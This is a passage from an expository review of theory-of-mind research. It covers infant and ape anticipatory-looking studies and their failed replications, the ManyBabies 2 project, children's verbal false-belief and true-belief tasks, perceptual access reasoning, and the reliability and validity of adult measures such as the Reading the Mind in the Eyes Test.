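| Novelty alone | Predicts longer looking at yellow every time | No prediction | No |
| Association of agent, object and place | Fits | Fits only if the agent must be facing the object | No |
| Distraction by the turning head | Does not apply | Fits | No |
| People search where they last saw a thing | Fits | Fits | Yes |
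| Ignorant people get things wrong | Fits | Predicts no preference | Yes |

The blindfold experiment therefore counts against explanations based on novelty, association and distraction. It does not exclude the search rule, because an infant could work out from experience that the woman cannot see and then expect her to search where she last saw the object. That would be mentalising about sight without an idea of belief. The blindfold also does not separate ignorance from false belief, since a woman who can't see the object move is both ignorant and mistaken. To separate them, researchers have to make sure the object is in neither box, as Southgate did.

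Another possible explanation is that infants who have just had their own view blocked react differently when they see the blindfold again, perhaps by staring at it, whatever they think the woman can see. The adults in Rothmaler's experiment, who understood how their blindfolds worked, showed no sign of using the woman's belief when they pressed a button. If adults tracked beliefs as readily as the infants seemed to, it would be surprising to find evidence of this in their eye movements but not in their button presses, though it is possible.

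Researchers have tested the same explanations with great apes. In 2016, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues found that apes looked ahead to where a person with a false belief would search. When the team replaced the people with inanimate shapes, the apes showed no clear preference. This counts against distraction and similar processes, although the apes also made fewer predictive looks overall. In 2019, Kano and colleagues let apes find out whether a barrier that looked opaque from a distance really was. Only the apes that had found it opaque expected a person behind it to search in the wrong place. Like the infants, these apes may have known what the person could see and applied the search rule.

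### Failed replications

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce these findings. In *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, Zimmer (2025) describes a 2018 survey by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. They counted a replication as successful if it found all the main effects of the original study and partial if it found only some. Failures and partial replications together outnumbered successes for every method.

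Southgate's study has replicated especially poorly. FORRT's replication database entry, *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, lists three failed attempts to replicate it. Kulke co-authored two of them, one of which tested whether spoken narration would help. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) also failed to reproduce the effect in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*.

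The third attempt in the database is the hardest to dismiss, because Southgate and Csibra took part in it. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, found that only about half of the infants looked at the correct window even when they did not need to consider the woman's beliefs, as one would expect from guessing between two windows. The infants who passed this test then failed to look at the correct window when the woman had a false belief.

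Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method is unsuitable for testing whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. If children do not predict what the woman will do when she knows where the ball is, where they look cannot show what they expect when she is mistaken. The failed replication therefore removes evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs but provides little evidence that they don't. It also weakens the evidence from the studies of autistic adults and blindfolded infants, which used versions of the same task.

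In a 2018 commentary on the earlier failed replications, Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Southgate argued that the replication teams had often changed the original procedures and that these changes could explain the different results. This is plausible for some studies, since toddlers lose interest quickly and a slower or more confusing film could stop them from making predictions. It doesn't explain the 2021 result well, because that came from a direct replication by a team that included two of the original authors. If infants succeed only under very particular procedures, defenders of early belief understanding need to explain which details matter and why.

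Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues replied in a commentary that "we don't know yet" whether infants understand false beliefs. Part of the difficulty is that many replications were partial. In some, children looked at the correct place when the agent's belief was true but showed no preference when it was false. Lindsey Powell and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the findings that replicate come from tasks children can pass by distinguishing people who know something from people who do not. This could explain the partial replications without assuming that the children understood false belief.

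### The bear and the mouse

Researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Baillargeon, Southgate, Perner, Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy, then designed a test together. Their project, ManyBabies 2, began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Forty-seven laboratories took part, and the team registered its predictions before collecting data.

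The film shows a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, which has two exits with a box beside each. In four practice trials, the mouse hides in one of the boxes and the bear follows it through the tunnel to the correct side. The first test trial then goes like this:

1. The mouse goes through the tunnel and hides in the box by one exit.
2. It jumps out and hides in the box by the other exit.
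3. The bear enters the tunnel.
4. The picture freezes for four seconds while the bear is out of sight, and the researchers record how much the participant looks at each exit.

In the knowledge condition, the bear watches the mouse hide, leaves briefly while the mouse stays where it is, then returns and watches it change boxes. In the ignorance condition, the bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel, then leaves through a door and returns only when the mouse is in the second box.

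The researchers predicted that participants who tracked what the bear knew would look at the mouse's side more in the knowledge condition. The table gives percentages calculated from the statistical models in the full manuscript, which Zimmer, a co-author, includes in her thesis. Here the Bayes factor measures the evidence for a difference between the conditions in either direction.

| Group and measure | Looks to the mouse's side: bear knows | Looks to the mouse's side: bear does not know | Bayes factor |
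|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first look | 62% | 40% | over 1,000 |
| Adults, looking time | 58% | 38% | over 1,000 |
| Toddlers, first look | 57% | 69% | 2.4 |
| Toddlers, looking time | 56% | 66% | 21.2 |

Adults did as predicted. Toddlers looked at the mouse's side in both conditions, and for longer when the bear did not know where the mouse was, which is the opposite of the prediction. About 61% of toddlers' first looks in the last practice trial were to the correct exit, so a failure to make predictions does not explain the result. Older toddlers and those who had done well in practice did not show the expected pattern either.

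Schuwerk and colleagues suggest that the film may have been too demanding for toddlers, who had to watch the mouse and also notice whether the bear was watching it. While the mouse changed boxes, toddlers looked back and forth between the two animals about 1.3 times on average, compared with 2.5 times for adults. If their only problem was overlooking the bear, toddlers who looked back and forth more often should have come closer to the predicted pattern, but they did not.

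Another possibility is that toddlers were bored. The knowledge condition was much like the practice trials, so they may have been losing interest by then, whereas the bear's long absence in the ignorance condition was new. During practice, toddlers had already begun to look at the correct exit less often, while adults had looked at it more often. Boredom could explain why toddlers looked less at the mouse's side when the bear knew where the mouse was, but not why they looked there so much when the bear didn't know.

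The researchers also consider a much richer explanation. Toddlers may have understood that the bear was ignorant and that the mouse knew this, and may have looked at the mouse's side because they expected the mouse to signal to the bear. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the data directly supports this idea. Like Jacob's suggestion that people treat arrows as signals, it needs a prediction that could fail. They propose getting one by making the animals less cooperative.

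### Ignorance and false belief

ManyBabies 2 has not yet tested false belief. In the ignorance condition, the bear never sees the mouse go into either box, so it has no reason to think the mouse is in one rather than the other. For the bear to have a false belief, it would have to see the mouse hide in the first box and then miss the move to the second. The consortium designed the films so that it could later add this condition without changing the mouse's movements.

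The adults' results are good evidence that their eye movements depend on whether the bear was there to see the mouse move. They could still have followed a rule about behaviour, such as that a chaser goes where it saw its target go. Only 38% of their looking time went to the mouse's side, so they seem to have expected the bear to choose the wrong exit. Tracking ignorance alone does not explain this, because if the adults had registered only that the bear did not know where the mouse was, they should have expected it to choose either exit equally often.

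This affects the false-belief version that Schuwerk and colleagues propose for adults. If the bear saw the mouse in the first box but didn't see it move, people who track the bear's belief should look at the first exit. People who simply expect an ignorant bear to go the wrong way, as these adults appeared to, should look there too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare a mistaken bear with an ignorant one, or remove the mouse so that both exits are wrong.

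For toddlers, the team recommends starting with simpler versions, such as one in which the bear stays in place and something blocks its view. A related project has begun to measure how toddlers react after the bear has appeared, such as whether their pupils widen, because they may notice that something is wrong even if they did not predict it. The main report was under review at *Child Development* in 2025 and was still listed as a preprint in February 2026.

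## Direct questions about false beliefs

Children's spoken answers about Sally and her marble are far more consistent across studies than toddlers' eye movements. Most three-year-olds say that Sally will look where the marble really is, and most five-year-olds say that she will look where she left it. Researchers disagree about what changes between those ages. Children might acquire the idea of a belief, or they might already have it and become able to manage the task. They might also learn a rule that gives the right answer without any idea of belief.

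### The age pattern

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies. Its main analysis covered 362 sets of results in which children judged someone else's false belief. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, and they did worse than chance until nearly three and a half. At three years and eight months they were right half the time. Each further year multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.94, so the expected score at four years and eight months is about 75%.

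Many details of the task made no detectable difference. Children did equally well whether the task used dolls or real people, whether they were asked what someone would think, say or do, and whether an object changed places or a container held something unexpected. In the unexpected-contents version, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets, and says what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds. Children were no better at reporting what they themselves had thought a minute earlier than at predicting what someone else would think.

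Other details did help. Presenting the move as a trick on the character multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.9, and removing the object altogether multiplied them by 2.17. Either change would raise a group's score from 50% to between 65% and 70%. But these changes helped children of all ages about equally, and none of them reliably brought the youngest above chance. Part of the improvement may also come from guessing rather than understanding. Fabricius and colleagues point out that when the object is gone, a child who would have named its real location can no longer do so and may guess instead, which by itself would raise a score of 20% towards 50%.

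Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of mind changes between the ages of three and five. Their analysis makes it hard to attribute the change to a quirk of one procedure. It provides weaker evidence about what replaces the early error, because 98% of the conditions offered only two possible answers. A child who stops naming the real location has to name the other one, whatever the child's reason for switching.

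### Two reasons to abandon the task

Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, argued that the task covers too little of theory of mind and demands too many other abilities. To pass, even a child who knows that beliefs can be false has to follow the story, understand the question and set aside the useful assumption that people who want something go to where it is.

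They supported this with tasks that are hard for three-year-olds even though they don't involve anyone's beliefs. In one, which Daniel Roth and Alan Leslie devised, an experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box and a basket behind a screen. A second box and basket sit in front of the screen. The experimenter puts another marble in the second box, moves that marble to the second basket, and asks where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds tend to get this wrong. They have to ignore what is in front of them and answer about a similar scene they can no longer see, much as they do when they answer about Sally.

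Bloom and German also argue that children who fail the task may still mentalise. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and then asked a parent for help. They named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had been absent when it was put there. This is not decisive, because a child might simply explain more to someone who has just come in. Phillips and Norby describe a result with one-year-olds that is harder to explain that way. An adult showed interest in an object and later searched for it, unsuccessfully in both cases tested. The infants favoured that object when pointing if the adult had not seen it move, but not if the adult had.

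Bloom and German also point out that three-year-olds and many older autistic children fail the same task, yet three-year-olds are much better at pretending, conversing and influencing what other people do. The task is therefore a poor measure of whatever separates the two groups.

They did not want to abolish the task, because they thought that passing it was informative even if failing it was not. Most of the criticism that followed was of the claim about passing.

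### Language, inhibition and memory

Small changes in wording can alter what children take a question to mean. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, argue that young children see the adult experimenter as a teacher and look for the point of an ambiguous question. They could easily take "Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?" as asking where Maxi needs to go to get it. Some languages make the intended meaning plainer. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children's Sensitivity to False Beliefs*, report that Chinese children understand a sentence about someone's false belief better when it uses *yiwei*, "falsely think", than when it uses the neutral verb *juede*. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change over others' false belief* reports that preschoolers do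 better on the unexpected-contents task when the experimenter uses *sanmak*, a similar Turkish verb.

These verbs may remove a misunderstanding, but they also tell the child that the person is wrong. If there are only two possible answers, a child who knows which is true can then choose the other without considering how the person came to be mistaken. Better performance with such a verb is therefore weak evidence that the child understood belief all along.

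Inhibition matters too, though perhaps not because children have to stop themselves from naming the marble's real location. *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, by Perner, Lang and Kloo, tested this with 56 children aged three to six. In the usual task, children predict where a character will look, and the real location is a tempting wrong answer. In another version, they explain why a character has looked in the wrong place, which should remove the temptation. The children also played a card game in which they had to switch from one sorting rule to another. Success at the card game correlated equally with both versions (0.65), whereas it should have correlated mainly with prediction if holding back the tempting answer were the only link between self-control and false-belief tasks.

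*Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that children with better executive function, which includes inhibition and working memory, later did better on false-belief tasks. Early false-belief scores did not predict later executive function. Executive function may help children learn about beliefs as well as answer questions about them. But it may equally help them learn a simpler rule, as Fabricius and colleagues note, so the correlation does not show what the children learned.

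Forgetting the story explains few of children's errors on false-belief questions. In the studies that Wellman and colleagues relied on most, children answered 98% of the control questions correctly. But control questions test only whether children remember the two locations, which is easier than using both to answer a question about another person.

Similar demands can affect adults. Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska (2026), in *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*, read two stories aloud to 76 Turkish women. Forty-one had recently begun learning to read, and the other 35 had learned as children and averaged 17 years of education. In one story, a boy puts a chocolate bar in a drawer. His sister moves it to a toy box, not knowing that he is watching through a window, and participants say where she thinks he will look. The number of words a woman could read aloud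 in a minute was the best predictor of her score, ahead of nonverbal intelligence and inhibition, and accounted for 49% of the variation.

The traditional scoring method gives a point for the second-order question only if the control questions are also answered correctly. By that method, the literate women scored 81% and the women learning to read scored 21%. On the second-order question alone, the scores were 84% and 51%. The learners had trouble with the control question about the real state of affairs, which they got right only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for the literate women. Many of the low scores therefore began with difficulty understanding the facts of the story or the purpose of the questions. The two groups also differed so much in schooling that the study cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of years spent answering teachers' questions.

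### Photographs and signs

In Zaitchik's photograph task, an object moves after someone has photographed it, and the child says where it is in the picture. The task was meant to show whether children have trouble with beliefs in particular. According to Bloom and German, three-year-olds fail it as well as the false-belief task, so their failure on the false-belief task may have nothing to do with reasoning about minds. Older autistic children pass the photograph and screen tasks but fail the false-belief task, which suggests that they have specific trouble with beliefs.

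Josef Perner and Susan Leekam objected that the photograph is not false, because it correctly shows the scene when it was taken and nobody expects it to change when the object moves. Sally's belief, by contrast, is about where her marble is now, and it is wrong. A child could pass the photograph task by remembering the earlier scene, without understanding that something can represent the present incorrectly.

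A signpost is a closer match. Suppose a sign points to the church to show where an ice-cream van is, and the van then drives to the school, but nobody turns the sign. The child has to say where the sign shows the van to be. Like Sally's belief, the sign is about the present and is wrong, but it involves no mental state. Children tend to start passing such tasks at about the same age as false-belief tasks. Dermot Bowler and his colleagues used a related task, in which a train goes wherever a signal sends it, even when the signal is wrong. Success at predicting the train's destination correlated with success on the false-belief task, both among autistic children and among other children.

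The sign results therefore weaken the conclusion that researchers drew from the photographs. Autistic children who fail false-belief tests may have difficulty with anything that misrepresents the present, including beliefs. The sign results cast less doubt on whether children who pass are mentalising. A four-year-old may well use one general idea, that a representation can be wrong, to understand both signs and beliefs, but applying that idea to Sally would still be mentalising.

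Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used the photograph comparison in a brain-scanning study in 2003. Adults read stories about people with false beliefs and stories about photographs that no longer matched the scene. The right temporoparietal junction responded more strongly to the stories about beliefs. Perner and his colleagues later compared beliefs with signs and found that the left junction responded to both, while the right responded more strongly to beliefs.

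Jason Mitchell argued in 2008 that the right-hand region was not specific to minds, because it also became active when people had to shift their attention to an unexpected place on a screen. Saxe and other colleagues replied with finer scans in which the two kinds of activity peaked close together but not in the same spot. Because the areas around the peaks overlap, these results are compatible with both views. Even if part of the region does specialise in beliefs, the scans show how adults read stories about beliefs, which does not establish how a four-year-old arrives at the answer "the basket".

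### Seeing, knowing and getting it right

Fabricius and colleagues think that most four- and five-year-olds reach the correct answer by perceptual access reasoning, which has two rules: people know only what they can see, and they act correctly if they know and incorrectly if they don't. The first rule leaves out memory. On this account, children think that knowledge lasts only as long as a person is in contact with the situation, so when Maxi comes back into the kitchen they consider only whether he can see the chocolate now. The second rule leaves out lucky guesses. In the researchers' own earlier work, which they cite, most children could say by age three whether another person saw something, and by four whether another person knew something. Children could answer the same questions about themselves about six months earlier.

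The rules also produce the correct answer in the unexpected-contents task, where a crayon box holds sweets. A child can reason that a newcomer cannot see the sweets, so she does not know about them and will answer wrongly. Because "crayons" is the only wrong answer available, the child can choose it without considering what the picture on the box would lead the newcomer to think.

In the following table, Maxi's cupboards are A, B and C, and he always starts by putting his chocolate in A.

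| What happens | Child goes by where the chocolate is | Child uses perceptual access reasoning | Child expects people to look where they last saw a thing | Child understands belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi leaves and misses a move to B | B (wrong) | A (right) | A (right) | A (right) |
| Maxi watches a move to B, leaves and returns | B (right) | A (wrong) | B (right) | B (right) |
| Maxi watches a move to B, leaves and misses a move to C | C (wrong) | A or B, by guessing | B (right) | B (right) |

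The second and third tasks can detect perceptual access reasoning, but a child who expects people to look where they last saw something passes all three. The crayon box task is better at ruling out that expectation, because the newcomer has never seen anything inside the box. No single task in this group rules out both strategies.

### Three cupboards

The third task can also be used to estimate how many children understand belief. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 100 children have passed the standard task and that a share p of them reason about belief. In the three-cupboard task those children all choose B, and the rest guess between the two empty cupboards, A and B. The proportion who answer correctly is then:

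p + (1 − p)/2

If 75 of the 100 children answer correctly, p is 50%, meaning that 50 understood and 25 of the other 50 guessed right. A fairly high score is therefore possible even when many of the children are guessing.

Fabricius and colleagues gave 40 five-year-olds three such tasks. In one, the child saw a pencil in a sweet box, watched the experimenter replace it with stickers, and said whether Elmo, who could see only the outside, would think there were sweets or a pencil inside. Elmo had no reason to think of a pencil. Over the three tasks, 64% of answers matched the false belief, 24% were irrelevant, like the pencil, and 12% named the real contents, identity or location. If we leave out the last group, 73% of answers were correct, and the formula gives a p of about 45%.

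Of the 40 children, 31 passed a standard two-location task, but only 13 answered all three of the harder questions correctly. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the errors, since nearly all the children answered the control questions correctly. In all three tasks, 32 children correctly said that the character would not know the truth. Fabricius and colleagues infer that understanding ignorance develops well before understanding false belief. However, the right answer to every question about knowledge was "no", so a child who tended to say "no" would have done well.

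Other three-option experiments gave conflicting results. In an early one by Fabricius and Khalil, the experimenter asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, such as whether someone would think a sponge painted like a rock was a sponge, a rock, or a toy bear's pretend car. Only about half of the five-year-olds who rejected the true answer accepted the false belief alone. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes the objection that three such questions in a row may confuse children. Perner and Horn asked a single open question instead, and about 90% of the four-year-olds who avoided the true answer chose the false belief.

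Fabricius and colleagues then ran seven studies with Perner and Horn's tasks and open question, changing minor details each time. Across the new and original results combined, the proportion was 64% for locations, 52% for a box with a familiar label and 88% for a plain box. By the formula, 4% of children would count as understanding belief if the experimenter used the labelled box, and 76% if the experimenter used the plain one.

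Part of the problem is that results in the location tasks depended on where the object started. Among children who avoided the true location, 90% chose correctly when the object started in the place where the character would later believe it to be, but only 39% did when it started in the irrelevant place. If every child had either understood or guessed evenly between the two remaining places, at least 50% should have been correct, so some children must have preferred the place where the object had been first. The experimenter asked where the character would look "first", and Fabricius and colleagues suggest that this word may have drawn children to that place. If so, neither the 90% nor the 39% reliably measures how many children understood the false belief.

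One of their results does not depend on the exact percentages. Children who avoided the true answer in one task tended to avoid it in the others. But among those children, choosing the false belief in one task did not predict choosing it in another. It should have if some four-year-olds understood belief and others did not. These comparisons involved only 36 to 55 children, too few to rule out a modest relationship.

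### Failing when the belief is true

Researchers long thought true-belief controls were too easy to be worth giving to children who passed the false-belief version. Fabricius and colleagues collected the published results for true-belief tasks in which an object is moved, covering 1,324 children in 19 publications. Three-year-olds passed 87% of the time, four-year-olds 76% and five-year-olds 53%, while older children passed 71% of the time. Fabricius and colleagues had predicted this dip on the basis of perceptual access reasoning, and had also found it in tasks where nothing changes location. In one of these, children saw a pencil in a bag of M&Ms and then watched the experimenter replace it with M&Ms. Many five-year-olds still said that someone who had not looked inside would think the bag held a pencil.

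The decline is much steeper in some studies than in others. In one by Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy, 21% of four-year-olds passed, 22% of five-year-olds, 15% of six-year-olds, 40% of eight-year-olds and 83% of ten-year-olds. Each age group had between nine and 14 children. The character in that study stayed and watched the move, so a child using perceptual access reasoning should have said that she would look in the right place. Fabricius and colleagues attribute the failures to the word "first" in the question, from which they think children infer that her first attempt will go wrong. They cite two results from Rai and Mitchell in which five-year-olds' success fell from about 85% to 25% when the question contained that word.

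### A question with an obvious answer

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür think that the children understand belief and are puzzled by the question. Everyone in the room has watched the object move and knows that the character watched too. People usually ask what someone thinks only when that person might be mistaken. According to Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True...*, such a question implies that there may be a hidden difference in perspective, so the child looks for one and chooses the empty box. Three-year-olds take the question literally and get it right. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022), in *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems*, suggest that by about ten, children have become better at working out why people ask odd questions.

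Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür tested this in several ways. Children had no difficulty with a version that used no words. They also did well when the experimenter acknowledged that the question was easy by calling it "a baby question". Task order may matter for the same reason. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* reports that children did much better on true-belief tasks when these came before the false-belief ones, so that the children had less reason to expect a trick. Fabricius and colleagues say their own checks found no such carry-over.

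Their collected data do not fit the obvious-question explanation neatly either. When the character stayed, or left and did not return, and the question did not include the word "first", children of about four and a half were right 94% of the time. The answer was just as obvious in these cases, so an obvious question is evidently not enough to mislead most children of that age. When the character left and came back, the figure fell to 78%, as perceptual access reasoning predicts, but most children still answered correctly. The very low scores came mainly when the question included "first", which hints that someone will make a mistake and so is the kind of conversational cue that Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür have in mind.

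The three-option tasks are a bigger problem for them. Elmo really is mistaken about the sweet box, so it makes sense to ask what he thinks, but some children chose the pencil. In another set of tasks, Fabricius and colleagues removed the information that gave the character a belief, and most children still predicted a mistake when they should have expected a guess. In Monograph Matters (2022), they replied to critics that most alternative explanations assume the tasks children fail are more demanding. They considered Beate Sodian's proposal more positive. She suggests that an implicit understanding of belief already guides what young children say about seeing and knowing.

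### The cat and the cow

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. A cat watches someone move a flower from one box to another. In half the versions, the cat then leaves and returns, and the experimenter asks where the cat will look first. In the rest, the cat stays, the experimenter reminds the child that the cat saw the move, and the question omits "first". The researchers also varied whether the story included a cow that had missed the move. Because the cow is mistaken about where the flower is, it makes sense to ask what each animal will do.

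The table gives the results for the 117 children who had already passed a standard false-belief task.

| Animals in the story | What the cat does after the move | Perceptual access reasoning predicts | The obvious-question account predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Leaves and returns | Failure | Failure | 20% correct |
| Cat | Stays | Success | Failure, unless something else helps | Above chance |
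| Cat and cow | Leaves and returns | Failure | Success | Above chance |
| Cat and cow | Stays | Success | Success | Above chance |

The third row matters most. A child using perceptual access reasoning should say that both animals will go to the wrong box, since neither returning animal can see the flower. A child who answers according to the flower's actual location should say that both will go to the right box. Children were able to give different, correct answers for the two animals in the same story. Schidelko and Rakoczy conclude that the children understood belief.

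Fabricius replied in 2026 that this result came from the older children. He calculated that seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 90% in that condition, as expected if they had come to understand belief, but four-and-a-half-year-olds scored only 55%, no better than guessing. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answered that he had included children who failed the initial false-belief task. Nobody claims that those children understand belief, and there were more of them among the four-year-olds. Without them, every age group was right at least 75% of the time.

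Rakoczy and Schidelko chose the right comparison, because the puzzle concerns children who pass false-belief tasks and fail true-belief ones. But the comparison includes very few children. If the 165 children were divided evenly among four conditions and four ages, each group would have about ten, and the four-year-old groups would have fewer after excluding children who failed the false-belief task. Rakoczy and Schidelko also acknowledge that this analysis is only exploratory, because they had not planned it clearly enough in advance.

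Simpler explanations could also account for the result. Fabricius and colleagues already hold that a reminder of what a character saw can stop children from applying their rules afresh when the character returns. A cow that missed the move might act as such a reminder by drawing attention to the fact that the cat saw it. A child who expects animals to look where they last saw something would also answer correctly about both the cat and the cow.

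Rakoczy and Schidelko suggest a compromise, in which children understand belief from about age four but sometimes fall back on perceptual access reasoning. This would explain why the same children can pass with a cow in the story and fail without one. To test it, researchers would have to ask each child many more than the usual two or three questions, because a child who lacks the idea of belief and a child who sometimes takes a shortcut can easily give the same few answers.

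## Test scores and what they correlate with

Most tests for older children and adults have many questions, so each person gets a score instead of a pass or fail. Researchers can then check whether people who score well on one test also score well on others. They measure this with a correlation, r, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Large correlations are rare in research on differences between people. In *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024) counted two tests as related if their correlation was at least 0.19, the median in such research.

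### Reliability and validity

Researchers need to know whether a test measures anything consistently before they ask what it measures. They can check its internal consistency, which is high if people who do well on some questions also do well on the rest. They can also give the same people the test again a few weeks later to see whether their scores are similar. If participants answer in their own words, two raters can score the answers independently and compare results.

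A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. If it measures mentalising, its scores should behave in certain ways:

- They should correlate with scores on other mentalising tests.
- They should correlate less with vocabulary, intelligence and the ability to recognise emotions.
- They should be related to things that mentalising is supposed to help with, such as getting on with other people.
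- They should differ between groups known to differ in mentalising.

These correlations only concern differences between people. If equally good mathematicians take a maths test in French, they all have to do maths to answer the questions, but their scores will mostly depend on how well they read French. Scores on a mentalising test could likewise correlate with vocabulary even if everyone was mentalising throughout. The scores would then be a poor guide to who mentalises best, but the correlation would not show that people can pass without mentalising.

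### How unreliable tests hide agreement

Random error in the scores makes two tests look less alike than they are:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

The true r is the correlation researchers would find if both tests were perfectly reliable. If each test has a reliability of 0.5, we should expect a correlation of only 0.5 between tests that measure exactly the same ability, and 0.3 between tests whose true r is 0.6.

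The next table applies this to the 207 students Montgomery and colleagues tested. In the higher-order false-belief test, students answer true-or-false questions about stories, such as whether one character thinks another is wrong about what a third wants.

| Pair of tests | Reliabilities | Expected r if both measure the same thing | Observed r | Implied true r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes Test and Strange Stories | 0.31 and 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
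| Eyes Test and higher-order false belief | 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Strange Stories and animated triangles | 0.48 and 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Strange Stories and higher-order false belief | 0.48 and 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The implied figures are rough. With about 195 people, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a range from just below zero to about 0.22. Dividing by 0.39 raises the top of that range to 0.57. These data therefore cannot show whether the Eyes Test and Strange Stories measure unrelated abilities or fairly similar ones.

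The reliabilities in the table are estimates of internal consistency. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha, and researchers conventionally want it to be at least 0.70. In its standardised form, it depends only on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, c:

alpha = k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

A test with 36 questions reaches an alpha of 0.70 when the average correlation between questions is 0.06, whereas a test with eight questions needs an average of 0.23. A long test can therefore have a respectable alpha even though its questions are only weakly correlated. Montgomery and colleagues used a version of the Eyes Test with only ten photographs, which helps to explain its low alpha.

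### How the Eyes Test got its answers

The full Eyes Test has 36 photographs. For one pair of eyes the options are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", and the participant gets a point for "distrustful". In The Transmitter's *It’s past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, critics of the test describe how its creators arrived at the answers:

1. They took photographs from magazines and chose a "correct" word and three "incorrect" ones for each.
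2. They showed the items to eight judges. They kept an item if at least five judges chose the "correct" word and no more than two chose the same "incorrect" one. Otherwise they changed the words and tried again with new judges.
3. They gave the 40 items that survived to 225 people. They kept an item if at least half chose the "correct" word and no more than a quarter chose the same "incorrect" one. Four items failed.

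No one found out what the people in the photographs had been thinking or feeling, and they may just have been posing. A "correct" answer is therefore one that agrees with the panel, so if the panel misread an expression, a participant who reads it accurately loses a point. This is called the ground-truth problem.

The judges chose only from four words that the test's creators had written for each photograph, so they did not reach agreement independently. If they had, their agreement would be some evidence about the expression. In a study published in 2019, people described the photographs in their own words. Fewer than 10% of their answers meant something similar to the "correct" word, and only 40% matched it even in being positive, negative or neutral. When people choose from the four words, they pick the "correct" one about 70% of the time.

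Test-takers may often choose the correct word by elimination. In a 2011 study, people who saw the photograph whose correct answer is "distrustful", but none of the answer options, rated the expression as positive on average. All four options are negative, so someone who sees a pleasant expression has to pick whichever word seems least wrong.

Other groups of people also do not always agree with the panel's answers. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, applied the original rules to large sets of existing data. In each of the six sets that recorded which word people chose, two to four items failed because too many people had picked the same "incorrect" word. They also mention a study in China in which over 60% of participants chose one "incorrect" word and fewer than 30% the "correct" one, and the researchers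 changed the answer key. Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, had 640 American students rate how well each word described its photograph. In a quarter of the items, the students rated a wrong word about as highly as the right one.

False-belief stories avoid this problem because the story determines what Sally believes. With films of real people, researchers can ask them afterwards what they were thinking, as in the Interview Task.

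### Emotions, words and the Eyes Test

Part of the original case for the Eyes Test was that 15 autistic people scored lower on it than non-autistic people. Many later studies, but not all, found a similar difference. The critics in The Transmitter point out that using this difference to support the test is circular if researchers also use low scores to show that autistic people have trouble mentalising. They add that some autistic people find eye contact very uncomfortable, which could make the test unpleasant for them.

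Another possible explanation is alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own emotions, which is common among autistic people and can make it harder to recognise emotions in faces. *Theory of mind is not theory of emotion* (Oakley, Brewer, Bird and Catmur, 2016) compared autistic adults with non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia. The groups did not differ on the Eyes Test, but the autistic group did worse on the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, in which participants watch people at a dinner and answer questions about what they think, feel and intend. Alexithymia was related to scores on the Eyes Test but not on the film.

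If both tests measured mentalising, the autistic group should have done worse on both or on neither. The result therefore suggests that the Eyes Test mostly measures emotion recognition, and Yeung and colleagues cite it as evidence for that view. It does not establish that the film measures mentalising, since following a long conversation between several people also requires other abilities.

*Sty in the Mind’s Eye* (2021), a meta-analysis of 61 studies with 8,611 participants, gives average correlations for the Eyes Test.

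| Scores on the Eyes Test compared with | Observed r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Other theory-of-mind tests | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Affective empathy | 0.13 | 0.19 |

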